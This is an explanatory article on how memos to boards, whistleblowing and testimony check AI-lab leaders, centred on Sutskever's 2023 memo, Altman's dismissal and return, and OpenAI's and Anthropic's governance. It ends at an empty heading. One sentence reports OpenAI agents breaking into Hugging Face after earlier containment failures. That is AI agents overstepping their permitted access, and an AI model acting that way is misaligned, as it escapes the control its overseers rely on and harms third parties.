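# Internal dissent and executive candour at AI labs: how memos to boards, whistleblowing and sworn testimony work as checks on leadership

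## Who oversees the leaders of an AI company, and what they are entitled to be told

Whistleblowing is when someone with inside knowledge reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to a person or body, inside or outside the organisation, that could act on it. Since 2020, employees, executives and directors at the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have accused the heads of those companies of misleading the board, the staff or the public, or of neglecting a danger. They have done so in memos, open letters, complaints to regulators and sworn testimony. Many of these disputes are about candour, which means telling those entitled to oversee you what they need to know, without false statements or misleading omissions.

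Most of the public record concerns one company, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. A boardroom crisis in 2023 and a later lawsuit made many of its internal documents public, while comparable documents at its rivals have mostly stayed private. The number of OpenAI cases is therefore poor evidence that its leaders are less candid than those of its rivals.

### What a board does

A corporation's board of directors chooses the chief executive, supervises them and can dismiss them. The executives hire and manage everyone else. In the usual arrangement, stockholders elect the directors, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes in an account of its own governance that only stockholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors, so employees, customers and the public do not.

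Directors see little of the company at first hand. A board meets roughly six to ten times a year, while the senior officers who run the business are there every day. *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023) quotes legal scholarship that makes this comparison. The ruling came from the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears many disputes inside American corporations. Directors therefore get most of their knowledge of the company from the people they supervise. This problem is most serious for independent directors, who are not employed by the company and have no major financial tie to it. They are free to ask executives awkward questions, but their distance from the company makes it hard to know which ones to ask.

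A chief executive can keep a board uninformed without lying. A well-documented example is Market Basket, a New England grocery chain with more than 30,000 employees, which was the subject of findings after a full trial in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (Laster, 2026). Its chief executive, Arthur Demoulas, gave directors past financial results every quarter, but they received annual budgets only until the company repaid a loan whose lender required them. Directors learned of new property purchases when the public did. Demoulas's personal lawyer served as corporate secretary and generally drafted the minutes of board meetings in a way meant to protect management.

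Three outside directors suspended Demoulas in 2025 and later dismissed him, although nobody doubted that he ran the shops well. Laster upheld both decisions in April 2026. The bylaws allowed dismissal without cause, so the directors did not have to prove misconduct. Demoulas failed to show that they had acted in bad faith, which was his burden. Under Delaware's business judgment rule, it was enough that independent directors honestly and rationally believed that his resistance to oversight threatened the company.

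An earlier board had dismissed the same man in 2014, citing his failure to give it information. He fought back with a staff walkout and a customer boycott that closed the stores and cost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The dispute ended when he and his sisters bought out the rival branch of the family for $1.6 billion and he returned as chief executive. The directors' legal power to dismiss him was not enough to keep him out, because the staff would not work for anyone else.

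### The duties that the law imposes

Delaware law governs the internal affairs of many large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and treats officers as agents of the company who report to the board. Agents have a duty to inform, which is set out in section 8.11 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that judges often follow. An agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the agent knows, has reason to know or should know, if the principal would want them or they are material to the agent's work. The one general exception covers facts that the agent cannot pass on without breaching a superior duty to someone else. An executive can therefore breach the duty by staying silent, and not knowing a fact is no defence if the executive should have known it.

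As Laster recounts, a Delaware judge held in 2010 that an officer is liable for failing to share information only if the failure came from gross negligence or disloyalty. An executive can therefore fall well short of the candour expected of them without being liable for damages. A board that has lost confidence in that executive can still dismiss them, so dismissal is a far more practical remedy than a lawsuit.

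In *Caremark* (1996), Chancellor William Allen ruled that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that the company has a reporting system designed to bring timely and accurate information to senior management and the board. A 1963 ruling had seemed to require directors to act only once they had grounds for suspicion. Allen set a high bar for liability, since only a sustained or systematic failure of oversight would count as bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court later recognised that directors can fail in this duty either by having no reporting system at all or by having one and consciously ignoring the information it produces.

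In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court revived a lawsuit that a lower court had dismissed, brought by a stockholder over a listeria outbreak at the ice cream manufacturer Blue Bell. The outbreak killed three people in 2015, and the company recalled every product and laid off over a third of its workforce. Managers had received reports of listeria, and the stockholder alleged that the board had no system through which it would have heard of them. *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (Atkins and Lockwood, 2019) explains that the court revived the suit because directors must at least try to set up board-level monitoring of a risk central to the business. For an AI developer, dangerous behaviour by its models looks like a risk of that kind. Stockholders still rarely win such cases. The law firm Jones Day's note on the ruling, *Delaware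 Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), repeats an old judicial description of the claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

The *McDonald's* ruling of January 2023 extended the duty of oversight to officers. Stockholders had sued David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, for ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court held that officers must gather information about their own areas and either deal with "red flags" there or report them upward. They may also have to report a particularly egregious red flag in someone else's area. Officers, like directors, are liable for oversight failures only if they acted in bad faith.

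Reporting "upward" usually means telling a more senior officer, which is little use if the concern is about that officer. In an earlier Delaware case about the insurer AIG, stockholders alleged that two senior executives had known of frauds in which the chief executive took part. The judge reasoned that they should have told the company's independent directors. The ruling came before any trial, and both men were also directors, so it does not settle what an officer who is not a director must do. But it supports the view that sending independent directors a memo about the chief executive can be part of an executive's job rather than an act of disloyalty.

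Few people can enforce these duties. The board can discipline, dismiss or sue an officer. A stockholder can sue an officer or a director on the company's behalf, but must first show that asking the board to sue would be futile or that the board wrongly refused. If the company goes bankrupt, the trustee can bring the claim without showing either. Claims against directors can also fail when a claim against an officer proceeds. In March 2023, according to the law firm Goodwin (2023), Laster dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors after letting the claim against Fairhurst proceed. Employees cannot enforce these duties as employees, though whistleblower laws such as California's SB 53 protect some of those who report concerns.

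### How OpenAI and Anthropic arrange it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 added a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit controlled, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. In 2023, the nonprofit's directors could therefore dismiss the chief executive, and they did not answer to stockholders. Investors in the subsidiary were entitled to profits of up to 100 times their original investment, and anything beyond that would have gone to the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. This board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

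OpenAI replaced that structure in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' interests. The Foundation initially held 26 per cent of the shares. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured before the change. One requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions about safety and security. Only the Foundation can appoint those directors. It can also remove them, though Not For Private Gain noted in an earlier update that it does not hold this power exclusively.

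Under OpenAI's own procedures, an internal advisory group assesses a new model's risks, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether it is safe to release. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had formally asked for two delays, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that it had met no pushback.

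The committee's weak point is its access to information. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time, has its own staff. The group also could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier containment failures before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

The two OpenAI boards also overlap heavily. At the restructuring, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI defends this as a way to avoid fragmented governance, but critics say the same people can hardly supervise themselves. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, as a director. He joined the safety committee but has no vote on the company's board.

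Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, lets a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elect four of its seven directors. The Trust is designed to have five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Its appointees first became a majority of the board in 2026, when Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, was joining. The founders control the other three seats through their 50.1 per cent of the general stockholder vote, under an arrangement that took effect around the company's stock market listing in November 2026.

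The Trust's special shares also entitle it to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. This right is narrower than a director's. Anthropic expects the board, rather than the Trust, to make the important decisions. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring decisions about risky releases to go to the board.

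Other details weaken the Trust's majority. One of its four seats was empty in October 2026, and the chief executive could break a tied vote under the charter then in force, according to the pseudonymous analysis *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The board's nominating committee can reject the Trust's choice for one designated seat of the four and put the matter to a vote of employees, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026). Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the company's filing. The agreement governing the Trust is not public, so outsiders cannot check exactly how stockholders might dissolve the Trust.

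### Where a worried insider can go

Someone inside an AI company who thinks its leaders are hiding something has several possible listeners, whose powers differ a good deal.

| Recipient | What the recipient can decide | What the recipient can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Whether to change the team's work or pass the concern up | Answers from the manager's own staff |
| Internal hotline or compliance office | Whether to investigate, and what to conclude; others usually decide the consequences | Cooperation from staff, as far as company rules require it |
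| Directors | Whether to hire outside investigators, dismiss the chief executive or sue | Documents and answers from executives, on pain of dismissal |
| Regulator or attorney general | Whether to investigate and seek penalties, within the limits of the law | Records and testimony, where the law grants that power |
| Legislature | Whether to hold hearings or change the law | Testimony and papers, if a committee issues a subpoena |
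| Press | Whether to publish | Nothing |
| Court | Who lawfully holds an office, who owes damages, what a company must stop doing | Documents and testimony under oath, once someone with the right to sue has done so |

McDonald's employees tried most of these. This account comes from Laster's ruling, which relied on the stockholders' complaint and company documents that the judge had to read in the stockholders' favour at that stage. More than thirty people saw Fairhurst pull a colleague onto his lap at a staff party in November 2018. Several told the compliance department, which found his conduct inconsistent with company standards. The matter reached a committee of directors within weeks. The chief executive, a close friend of Fairhurst's, proposed that the company depart from its zero-tolerance policy and take away half of Fairhurst's target bonus for that year. The directors agreed, and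 Fairhurst kept his job until another incident a year later.

Restaurant workers had meanwhile taken their complaints outside the company. They filed with the federal agency for workplace discrimination in 2016 and again in 2018, and went on strike in ten cities. A senator wrote to the chief executive, and in June 2019 eight senators sent ten questions. Such letters are not legally binding, but by then the directors were receiving regular reports on harassment and management was rewriting its policies and training. Stockholders eventually obtained internal records and sued.

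### Five questions to ask of any case

The complaint about Fairhurst got a hearing from directors and a finding in its favour, and he stayed in charge of human resources. Whether a concern has worked as a check on leadership is easier to judge in stages:

1. Did the concern reach someone able to act?
2. Did anyone check it?
3. Did anyone take action?
4. Did the action last?
5. What did it cost the person who spoke?

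In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI company discovers that colleagues skipped a required safety test on a model due for release. She writes to an independent director, who is able to act and reads the message that evening. The director forwards it to the chief executive and asks whether there is a problem. The chief executive replies that the team is handling it, and nobody opens the test logs. The warning changes nothing, and the model is released on schedule. A month later the engineer's manager, who has seen the forwarded message, moves her off the safety team. If the skipped test ever comes up in court, the director can truthfully testify that the board received the warning and raised it with management.

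## The 2023 memos to OpenAI's board

In the autumn of 2023 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, sent three of the company's directors a 52-page memo accusing the chief executive, Sam Altman, of habitual dishonesty. On 17 November those directors and Sutskever, who also sat on the board, dismissed Altman. Their public explanation was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Altman returned within a week.

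The fullest account of the memo comes from Sutskever's deposition, or pre-trial questioning under oath, on 1 October 2025. It was part of a lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI by Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and left its board in 2018. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, wanted Sutskever to confirm what he had written about Altman. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, went through the memo's claims and asked how he knew them.

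### How the complaints reached the directors

The board had six members. Three were OpenAI executives: Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the company's president. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy specialist at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. A majority required four votes, so Sutskever and the independent directors could remove Altman only if all four agreed.

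Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. Eddy read him a line from a Wall Street Journal excerpt from Keach Hagey's book that, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, drew on insider accounts. Hagey had written that Sutskever was waiting for the board's dynamics to allow Altman's replacement. Sutskever agreed, and explained that he had needed a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left in quick succession, for reasons he no longer remembered, which made such a majority possible. He testified that removal had not been feasible before then, so "planning" was the wrong word for what he had been doing.

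In his deposition, Sutskever described a document that he put together because directors asked for it, but his trial testimony in May 2026 left a somewhat different impression. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he spent about a year collecting evidence for the board. This matters a little because someone who collects material against a colleague for a year is likely to pass over what does not fit. The deposition transcript is probably the safer guide, since it records his own words at length.

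Executives have a duty to inform the board, and because Sutskever waited, the independent directors went about a year without knowing what he knew. But a complaint to the full board would also have gone to Altman and Brockman, who were both members. If a majority friendly to them had then dismissed it, Sutskever would have put himself at risk and achieved nothing.

The independent directors already had doubts of their own. Toner described them in a May 2024 podcast interview, transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She said the directors had been trying to set up better structures and processes to deal with problems between Altman and the board. Then, mostly in October 2023, two executives began to tell the directors things they had not felt comfortable sharing before. The executives said they could not trust Altman, spoke of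 "psychological abuse", and thought he was the wrong person to lead the company to artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They also saw no point in giving him feedback, because they did not believe he would change.

Toner did not name the two executives in that interview. One was evidently Sutskever, since she testified that the decision started in part when he reached out to confide his concerns (Fortune, 2026). The other was very probably Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Murati supplied most of Sutskever's evidence, and Reuters reported his trial testimony that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time". When the New York Times reported that her worries had helped to persuade the board, Murati played them down. Toner has complained that executives later tried to minimise what they had told the directors.

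Sutskever hardly knew Toner and McCauley when he turned to them. He saw them about as often as the board met, and he testified that he had not interacted with either frequently in 2023. He had also expressed support, at least once, for removing Toner from the board, after she published a paper in October that he considered close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director.

After some of these conversations, one or more of the independent directors asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots. He thought it was most likely D'Angelo, though it might have been all three together. Sutskever therefore wrote the memo in response to a request from people entitled to oversee Altman. He said he wanted them to know what it contained, and that he thought the right response was to dismiss Altman.

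He sent the memo only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley because his discussions had been with them alone. He kept it from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, Altman would "find a way to make them disappear". He used a form of disappearing email because he worried that the memos would leak. When Molo pressed him on what he had feared from a leak, he said only that it was "a generalized concern".

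Sutskever also sent the board a second memo, which criticised Brockman. Sutskever's lawyers had a copy at the time of the deposition but had not handed it over, and the two sides ended the day arguing about whether Musk's team had asked for it. The deposition therefore gives little idea of the case against Brockman.

Toner said that the independent directors and Sutskever discussed the matter intensively for several weeks and told almost no one except their lawyers. On 17 November they removed Altman as chief executive and director, removed Brockman from the board, and named Murati interim chief executive.

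### What Sutskever knew, and how he knew it

Sutskever wrote on the memo's first page that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. Sutskever confirmed under oath that this had been his view and that he had already told the independent directors this in person. The rest of the memo set out his evidence, which he described as many small pieces that together painted a picture.

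That is a sensible way to support such a charge, because a long run of small deceptions seldom leaves one decisive document. But it works only if most of the pieces are sound, and Eddy's questions showed that Sutskever had checked few of them.

| Claim in the memo | How Sutskever knew | What he did to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman told Sutskever and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | Partly first-hand, since Altman had spoken to him | He did not say |
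| Altman neither accepted nor rejected demands by Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI executive, to run all research and have Brockman dismissed | He was on one side of the dispute, but did not know the exact demands | He did not say |
| Altman lied to Murati about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about a safety review | Murati, with screenshots | He did not ask Kwon |
| Altman set Daniela Amodei, another former OpenAI executive, against Murati | Murati | He did not say |
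| Altman subtly retaliated after Murati gave him feedback | Murati, with screenshots | He did not ask Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between the two |
| The start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati, repeating what Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive, had told her | He did not ask Lightcap |
| Brockman had left an earlier employer on bad terms | Murati | He did not ask Brockman |

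The two claims that Sutskever knew best also have a possible innocent explanation. Altman may have told two people different things about the company's future because he wanted to deceive them, or because he had not made up his mind and disliked disappointing either. When Eddy asked Sutskever whether he had perceived the Pachocki episode as lying, Sutskever's lawyer cut the questioning short before he answered. In the dispute with Amodei, Sutskever complained that Altman had failed to turn down demands that Sutskever thought unfair, which is more a criticism of weak management than of dishonesty. The complaint was also old by 2023, since Dario and Daniela Amodei had left OpenAI about three years earlier and gone on to found Anthropic.

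The claim about the safety review is more serious because it concerned a check on the release of a product. The memo's section on it was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". The DSB was the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. Sutskever could not say whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review, or whether Altman had supported or opposed sending it there. At the time he had thought he knew Altman's position, but he said that in hindsight he had known it only second-hand.

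The Y Combinator claim was even weaker because it had passed through two people before it reached him. Paul Graham, who co-founded the incubator, has publicly denied that it fired Altman.

When asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, Sutskever said more than once that it had not occurred to him. He had fully believed what Murati told him. He suggested in the memo that the directors might talk to two colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether anyone had and never discussed it with the other directors. To his knowledge, no director spoke to Peter Welinder, whom the memo listed as a witness. Sutskever told Eddy that he had since learned the "critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", and that second-hand knowledge should prompt further investigation.

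These admissions weaken the memo, though perhaps less than they seem to. Some of the screenshots showed what people had actually written, including texts between Altman and Brockman, and a genuine text message does not become hearsay because a colleague passed it on. The screenshots could still mislead, because Murati chose what to pass on and Sutskever chose what to include. If Murati was the second executive in Toner's account, the directors had also heard her describe her own experiences, so they had a first-hand account of some of what Sutskever knew only second-hand.

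The directors' main difficulty was that nearly all their material came from two people who agreed with each other and had been talking to each other for a long time. One of them, Murati, became interim chief executive when the board removed Altman. Nothing in the deposition suggests that she provided the material for that reason, but her promotion would lead an investigator to look for a third witness.

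Murati later backed the memo's general charges under oath. In testimony reproduced in Futurism's *Under Oath* (2026), she was asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023. After a very long pause, she replied "not always". She also agreed that he had undermined her and set other executives against one another. The directors had no such sworn evidence when they voted, but her testimony makes it hard to argue that Sutskever had simply misunderstood her.

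When Sutskever gave his deposition, he still held a valuable stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. He therefore had little to gain by standing by a memo that embarrassed its chief executive, which makes his confirmation of the central charge more believable. His regrets about the evidence helped OpenAI, so the same interests are a reason to treat those regrets with slightly more caution.

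### What the directors said they had not been told

The independent directors did not rely on the memo alone. Toner testified that no single event caused the dismissal. According to Fortune, she and her colleagues spoke of "a pattern of behavior" that concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Fortune (2024) reported that she has also rejected the theory, popular at the time, that a technical advance had frightened the directors. Most of her examples became public only in the May 2024 interview.

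Her best-known example is ChatGPT. She said OpenAI released it in November 2022 without telling the board in advance, and that the directors learned of it on Twitter. Altman has not really disputed this. He says the company regarded ChatGPT as a low-key research release, that the model behind it had been available for about eight months, and that he had talked a good deal with the board about release plans. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, an essay that tests her claims, accepts the facts but doubts that they matter much, because nobody has produced a rule or expectation that Altman broke. Few people at OpenAI foresaw how popular ChatGPT would become. The essay quotes a report in The Atlantic that staff bet on the number of users in the first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000.

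Taken alone, the launch is weak evidence of deceit and better evidence of how little the board expected to be told. According to the Daily Journal, Toner testified in 2026 that she was used to directors not being informed about things. That reflects badly on Altman, and somewhat on the directors, who could have required notice of new products but apparently had not.

Toner said that Altman never told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that invests in young AI companies, while constantly presenting himself as a board member with no financial interest in the company. In February 2024, three months before her interview, OpenAI had said that putting the fund in Altman's name was the quickest way to start it, that the arrangement was always meant to be temporary, and that Altman had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. It became public in April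 2024 that he no longer owned it.

Even if, as OpenAI says, Altman made no money from the fund, the directors had good reason to want to know about it. A board would normally expect a chief executive to tell it that he legally owns a fund bearing the company's name. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* found no public statement in which Altman claimed to have no financial interest of any kind. He told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, which was true. Toner may have had private remarks to the board in mind, but she has not quoted any.

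She also made a graver accusation, that Altman had on several occasions given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, so directors could not tell how well they were working. She gave no dates or details. Bret Taylor, who chaired the board by the time of the interview, did not respond to this point specifically. In the statement that Transformer prints, he cited a later review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that concerns about product safety or security had not led to Altman's dismissal.

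Taylor's reply does not contradict Toner, because directors can lose faith in a chief executive who misreports safety procedures without believing that any particular product is dangerous. But an accusation without specifics is hard to answer or check. The closest thing to an example is the memo's section on GPT-4 Turbo, which alleges that Altman misled Murati, not the board.

The remaining incident concerned a paper Toner co-wrote in October 2023, which many readers saw as critical of OpenAI and more favourable to Anthropic. Altman was unhappy about it, and Toner said he then lied to other directors to push her off the board. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* quotes a New York Times report that Altman told directors McCauley wanted Toner gone, and that McCauley said this was "absolutely false" when they asked her. The Wall Street Journal's milder account was that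 Altman had left a misleading perception of what another director thought. Altman said he "very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection of events.

Sutskever's testimony complicates this story, because he had told Altman at least once that he supported Toner's removal. Altman could therefore truthfully have said that one of her colleagues wanted her out. The public evidence that he falsely attributed the same view to McCauley consists of people's recollections. This episode is still probably the most important of Toner's examples, because the directors could compare what Altman had said to each of them, and by several accounts they did. For her other examples, they depended on executives or on what they themselves had not heard.

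The Daily Journal reports that Altman said at the 2026 trial that he doubted a lack of candour was the board's full reason for dismissing him, and added that the directors had asked him to come back the next morning. In Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer hinted at another motive when she asked about Toner's past connection to Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, and its ties to Anthropic's leaders. Sutskever had only vague knowledge of the connection. He recalled that Anthropic and the board briefly discussed a merger on the weekend after the dismissal, but he did not say that those talks began before the vote.

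Toner answers the charge that her examples are small by saying that Altman could always find an innocuous explanation for any one of them. After years of this, she said, all four directors who voted against him had concluded that they could not believe what he told them. That is a coherent reason for a part-time board to replace a chief executive, but outsiders can hardly assess it without seeing many of the incidents.

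### Four choices and what they cost

The directors decided to keep their plan secret from nearly everyone. Toner and Sutskever have both justified this by saying that Altman would have stopped the plan if he had found out. The voting arithmetic supports them, because Altman needed to win over only one of the four directors to prevent a majority. By Toner's account, he was also already trying to remove her, and replacing her with an ally would have split the board three to three.

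But the secrecy also meant the directors didn't know how people would react. Sutskever seriously misjudged OpenAI's employees, whom he had not expected to feel strongly either way about Altman's dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, WilmerHale found that the directors gave key stakeholders no advance notice and did not foresee that their actions would destabilise the company. A few conversations with senior staff or with Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, might have warned them, though any of those people could have told Altman.

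The disappearing email involved the same trade-off. It lowered the chance of a leak, but a board that expects its decision to be challenged needs a secure record of what it relied on. Copies survived, and the memo about Altman became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit.

Accounts differ on how quickly the directors acted. Toner called them careful and deliberate, and described several weeks of discussion. Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed", and blamed the board's inexperience in board matters. WilmerHale likewise found that the board acted on an "abridged timeframe", without a full inquiry and without giving Altman an opportunity to respond to the directors' concerns. These accounts are compatible if the directors spent weeks deciding but very little time testing the evidence or preparing for the aftermath.

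Altman's reply would have been useful to the directors, even if they had already decided that they could not rely on his answers. He might have produced a document that disproved one of Murati's claims, or given an explanation that Kwon or Lightcap could contradict. The directors would also have had an answer when employees later asked whether he had received a fair hearing. Still, there was a case for acting quickly without hearing him out, because every extra day made discovery more likely.

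They also voted without an outside investigator. The law did not require one, and WilmerHale later accepted that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. An investigator would have needed company records and interviews, which would have been hard to hide from Altman for long. Secrecy therefore protected the directors' majority but kept them from checking the memo. Voting without an investigator was their most damaging choice, because a competent lawyer could have found the memo's weaknesses in a few days of interviews. WilmerHale's review, conducted after Altman's return, covered more than 30,000 documents and included dozens of interviews.

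Short of a full investigation, the directors could have spoken to McGrew and Ryder, as Sutskever had suggested. They could also have suspended Altman while someone investigated, as Market Basket's directors did with their chief executive in 2025. A suspension would have removed his control over the inquiry and let witnesses speak while he was out of the office. It might still have provoked a staff revolt, and it would have given Altman time to organise against the board. But the directors would at least have been asking employees to wait for findings rather than to accept a final decision.

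Finally, the directors published an accusation without an example. WilmerHale concluded that their statement correctly described the board's decision and reasons, and there were reasons to leave out details. The executives had spoken in confidence, and Toner has said that staff were afraid of what Altman might do to people who crossed him. Much of the memo was unverified, so publishing its contents could have been unfair to Altman and legally risky for the board. And because the directors' complaint was about a pattern, any single incident they picked would have looked trivial.

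Those were reasons to leave out the memo, but the directors also had facts that did not come from it. For instance, they could have disclosed that Altman had not told them he owned the Startup Fund, which would not have exposed any executive. Instead, employees and investors had to decide whether to trust a chief executive they knew or an accusation they could not examine, while outsiders speculated about a dangerous breakthrough. By the time Toner gave her list of examples, Altman had been back in his job for six months. That same month, she and McCauley complained that OpenAI had not published WilmerHale's full report, and *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* points out that critics had made much the same complaint about the board's own statement.

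It is hard to measure how much the memo harmed Sutskever. He expressed regret within days and signed a letter supporting Altman's return, then left OpenAI in May 2024. He testified that he left because he had a big new vision that better suited a new company. He kept his OpenAI shares, which were worth about $7 billion by May 2026, according to Reuters. This does not look like retaliation. The consequences were more immediate for Toner and McCauley, two of the directors who had acted on his memo, who lost their seats. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

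## How the 2023 dismissal was reversed, and what the outside review found

Altman's dismissal lasted five days. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they agreed to take him back on 21 November 2023, after most of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. The new board hired a law firm to review the episode. People still disagree about whether the review cleared Altman, partly because OpenAI published only a short summary of it.

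### From dismissal to return

The board announced the dismissal on Friday 17 November. It also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company and report to the new chief executive. Brockman resigned a few hours later, as Giles reported in *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out* (2023).

Over the weekend, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft negotiated with the four remaining directors. Murati, whom the directors had just made interim chief executive, moved to rehire Altman, according to Fortune (2023). During the crisis, Altman texted her to ask whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." The exchange later became evidence in Musk's lawsuit and the source of many internet jokes (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026).

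The talks failed. Early on Monday 20 November, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he had hired Altman and Brockman to run an AI research group. OpenAI presented another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. By late that morning, more than 500 of about 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit, according to *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023). The letter was still circulating when that count was made.

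The directors agreed on Tuesday 21 November to rehire Altman and Brockman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, joined as chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined. On 29 November OpenAI published messages from Altman and Taylor confirming the arrangement. Murati became chief technology officer again, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board.

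The old directors prevailed on some points. The letter had demanded that all of them resign, but D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman and Brockman returned as executives but not as directors. The new board also promised an independent review of what had happened.

### Why the legal power was not enough

After Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors still had a majority on the four-member board. If they had refused to give way, Altman would have had no obvious way to force them out. Shontell identified D'Angelo as the next director Altman's supporters might win over, because his switch would have split the board two against two.

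Investors could not vote the directors out either. *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023) reports that OpenAI had asked investors and employees to accept that its charter, a statement of the principles it was meant to follow, "always comes first", even if they lost their whole financial stake. Formally, the board had about as much protection from commercial pressure as it could want, but it could not stop the people who made the company valuable from leaving.

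#### Microsoft's job offer

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024), but had no seat on the board. Its influence during the crisis came mainly from its promise of a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted one. Hetzner judged that this promise forced the board to act. Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, also offered to match the pay of anyone who left.

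An employee who resigns alone loses colleagues and a project as well as a salary. Microsoft's offer meant that OpenAI's staff would lose much less, because they could all move together and keep working under Altman. It also weakened the board's best argument for holding out, that the nonprofit existed to serve its mission and not to preserve a company. If the staff had moved, they would probably have kept building similar systems at Microsoft, where the nonprofit board had no authority.

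Microsoft had reasons to hope that nobody would accept the offer. Shontell pointed out that Microsoft might still have owed OpenAI billions of dollars while paying for a new research organisation. It also used OpenAI's models in its office software and sold access to them through its cloud business, so a collapse at OpenAI could have disrupted both. In his message of 29 November, Altman thanked Microsoft's leaders for being ready to welcome everyone "if we couldn't achieve our primary goal", which suggests that the move was a fallback.

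#### The employee letter

The letter's signatories told the directors that their conduct had shown they did "not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". They also accused the directors of undermining the company's mission, negotiating in bad faith, being willing to destroy the company and failing to produce evidence against Altman (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). The signatories said they would "imminently" take the jobs at Microsoft unless all the directors resigned.

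Both Sutskever and Murati signed the letter. He had written the memo against Altman and she had supplied most of its screenshots, so few people knew the directors' evidence better. Most of the other signatories had not seen any of it. Their complaint was fair, since the directors had published a serious accusation without an example, but it has no bearing on whether the accusation was true.

Sutskever's deposition gives some support to the charge that the directors would let the company be destroyed. He described a meeting at which executives told the board that OpenAI would not survive without Altman, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. He recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent, and thought she had put it even more directly. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but his answer at the time was "definitely"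 no. Her position was coherent for a director of a nonprofit with a mission to protect humanity. But it was a disastrous thing to tell people whose jobs depended on the company, particularly when the directors had not told them of any danger that might justify closing it.

Shontell added that she understood one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the letter. She did not name the firm or her source, so this is weak evidence. Even if it is true, hundreds of employees still chose to sign.

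#### The share sale and the investors

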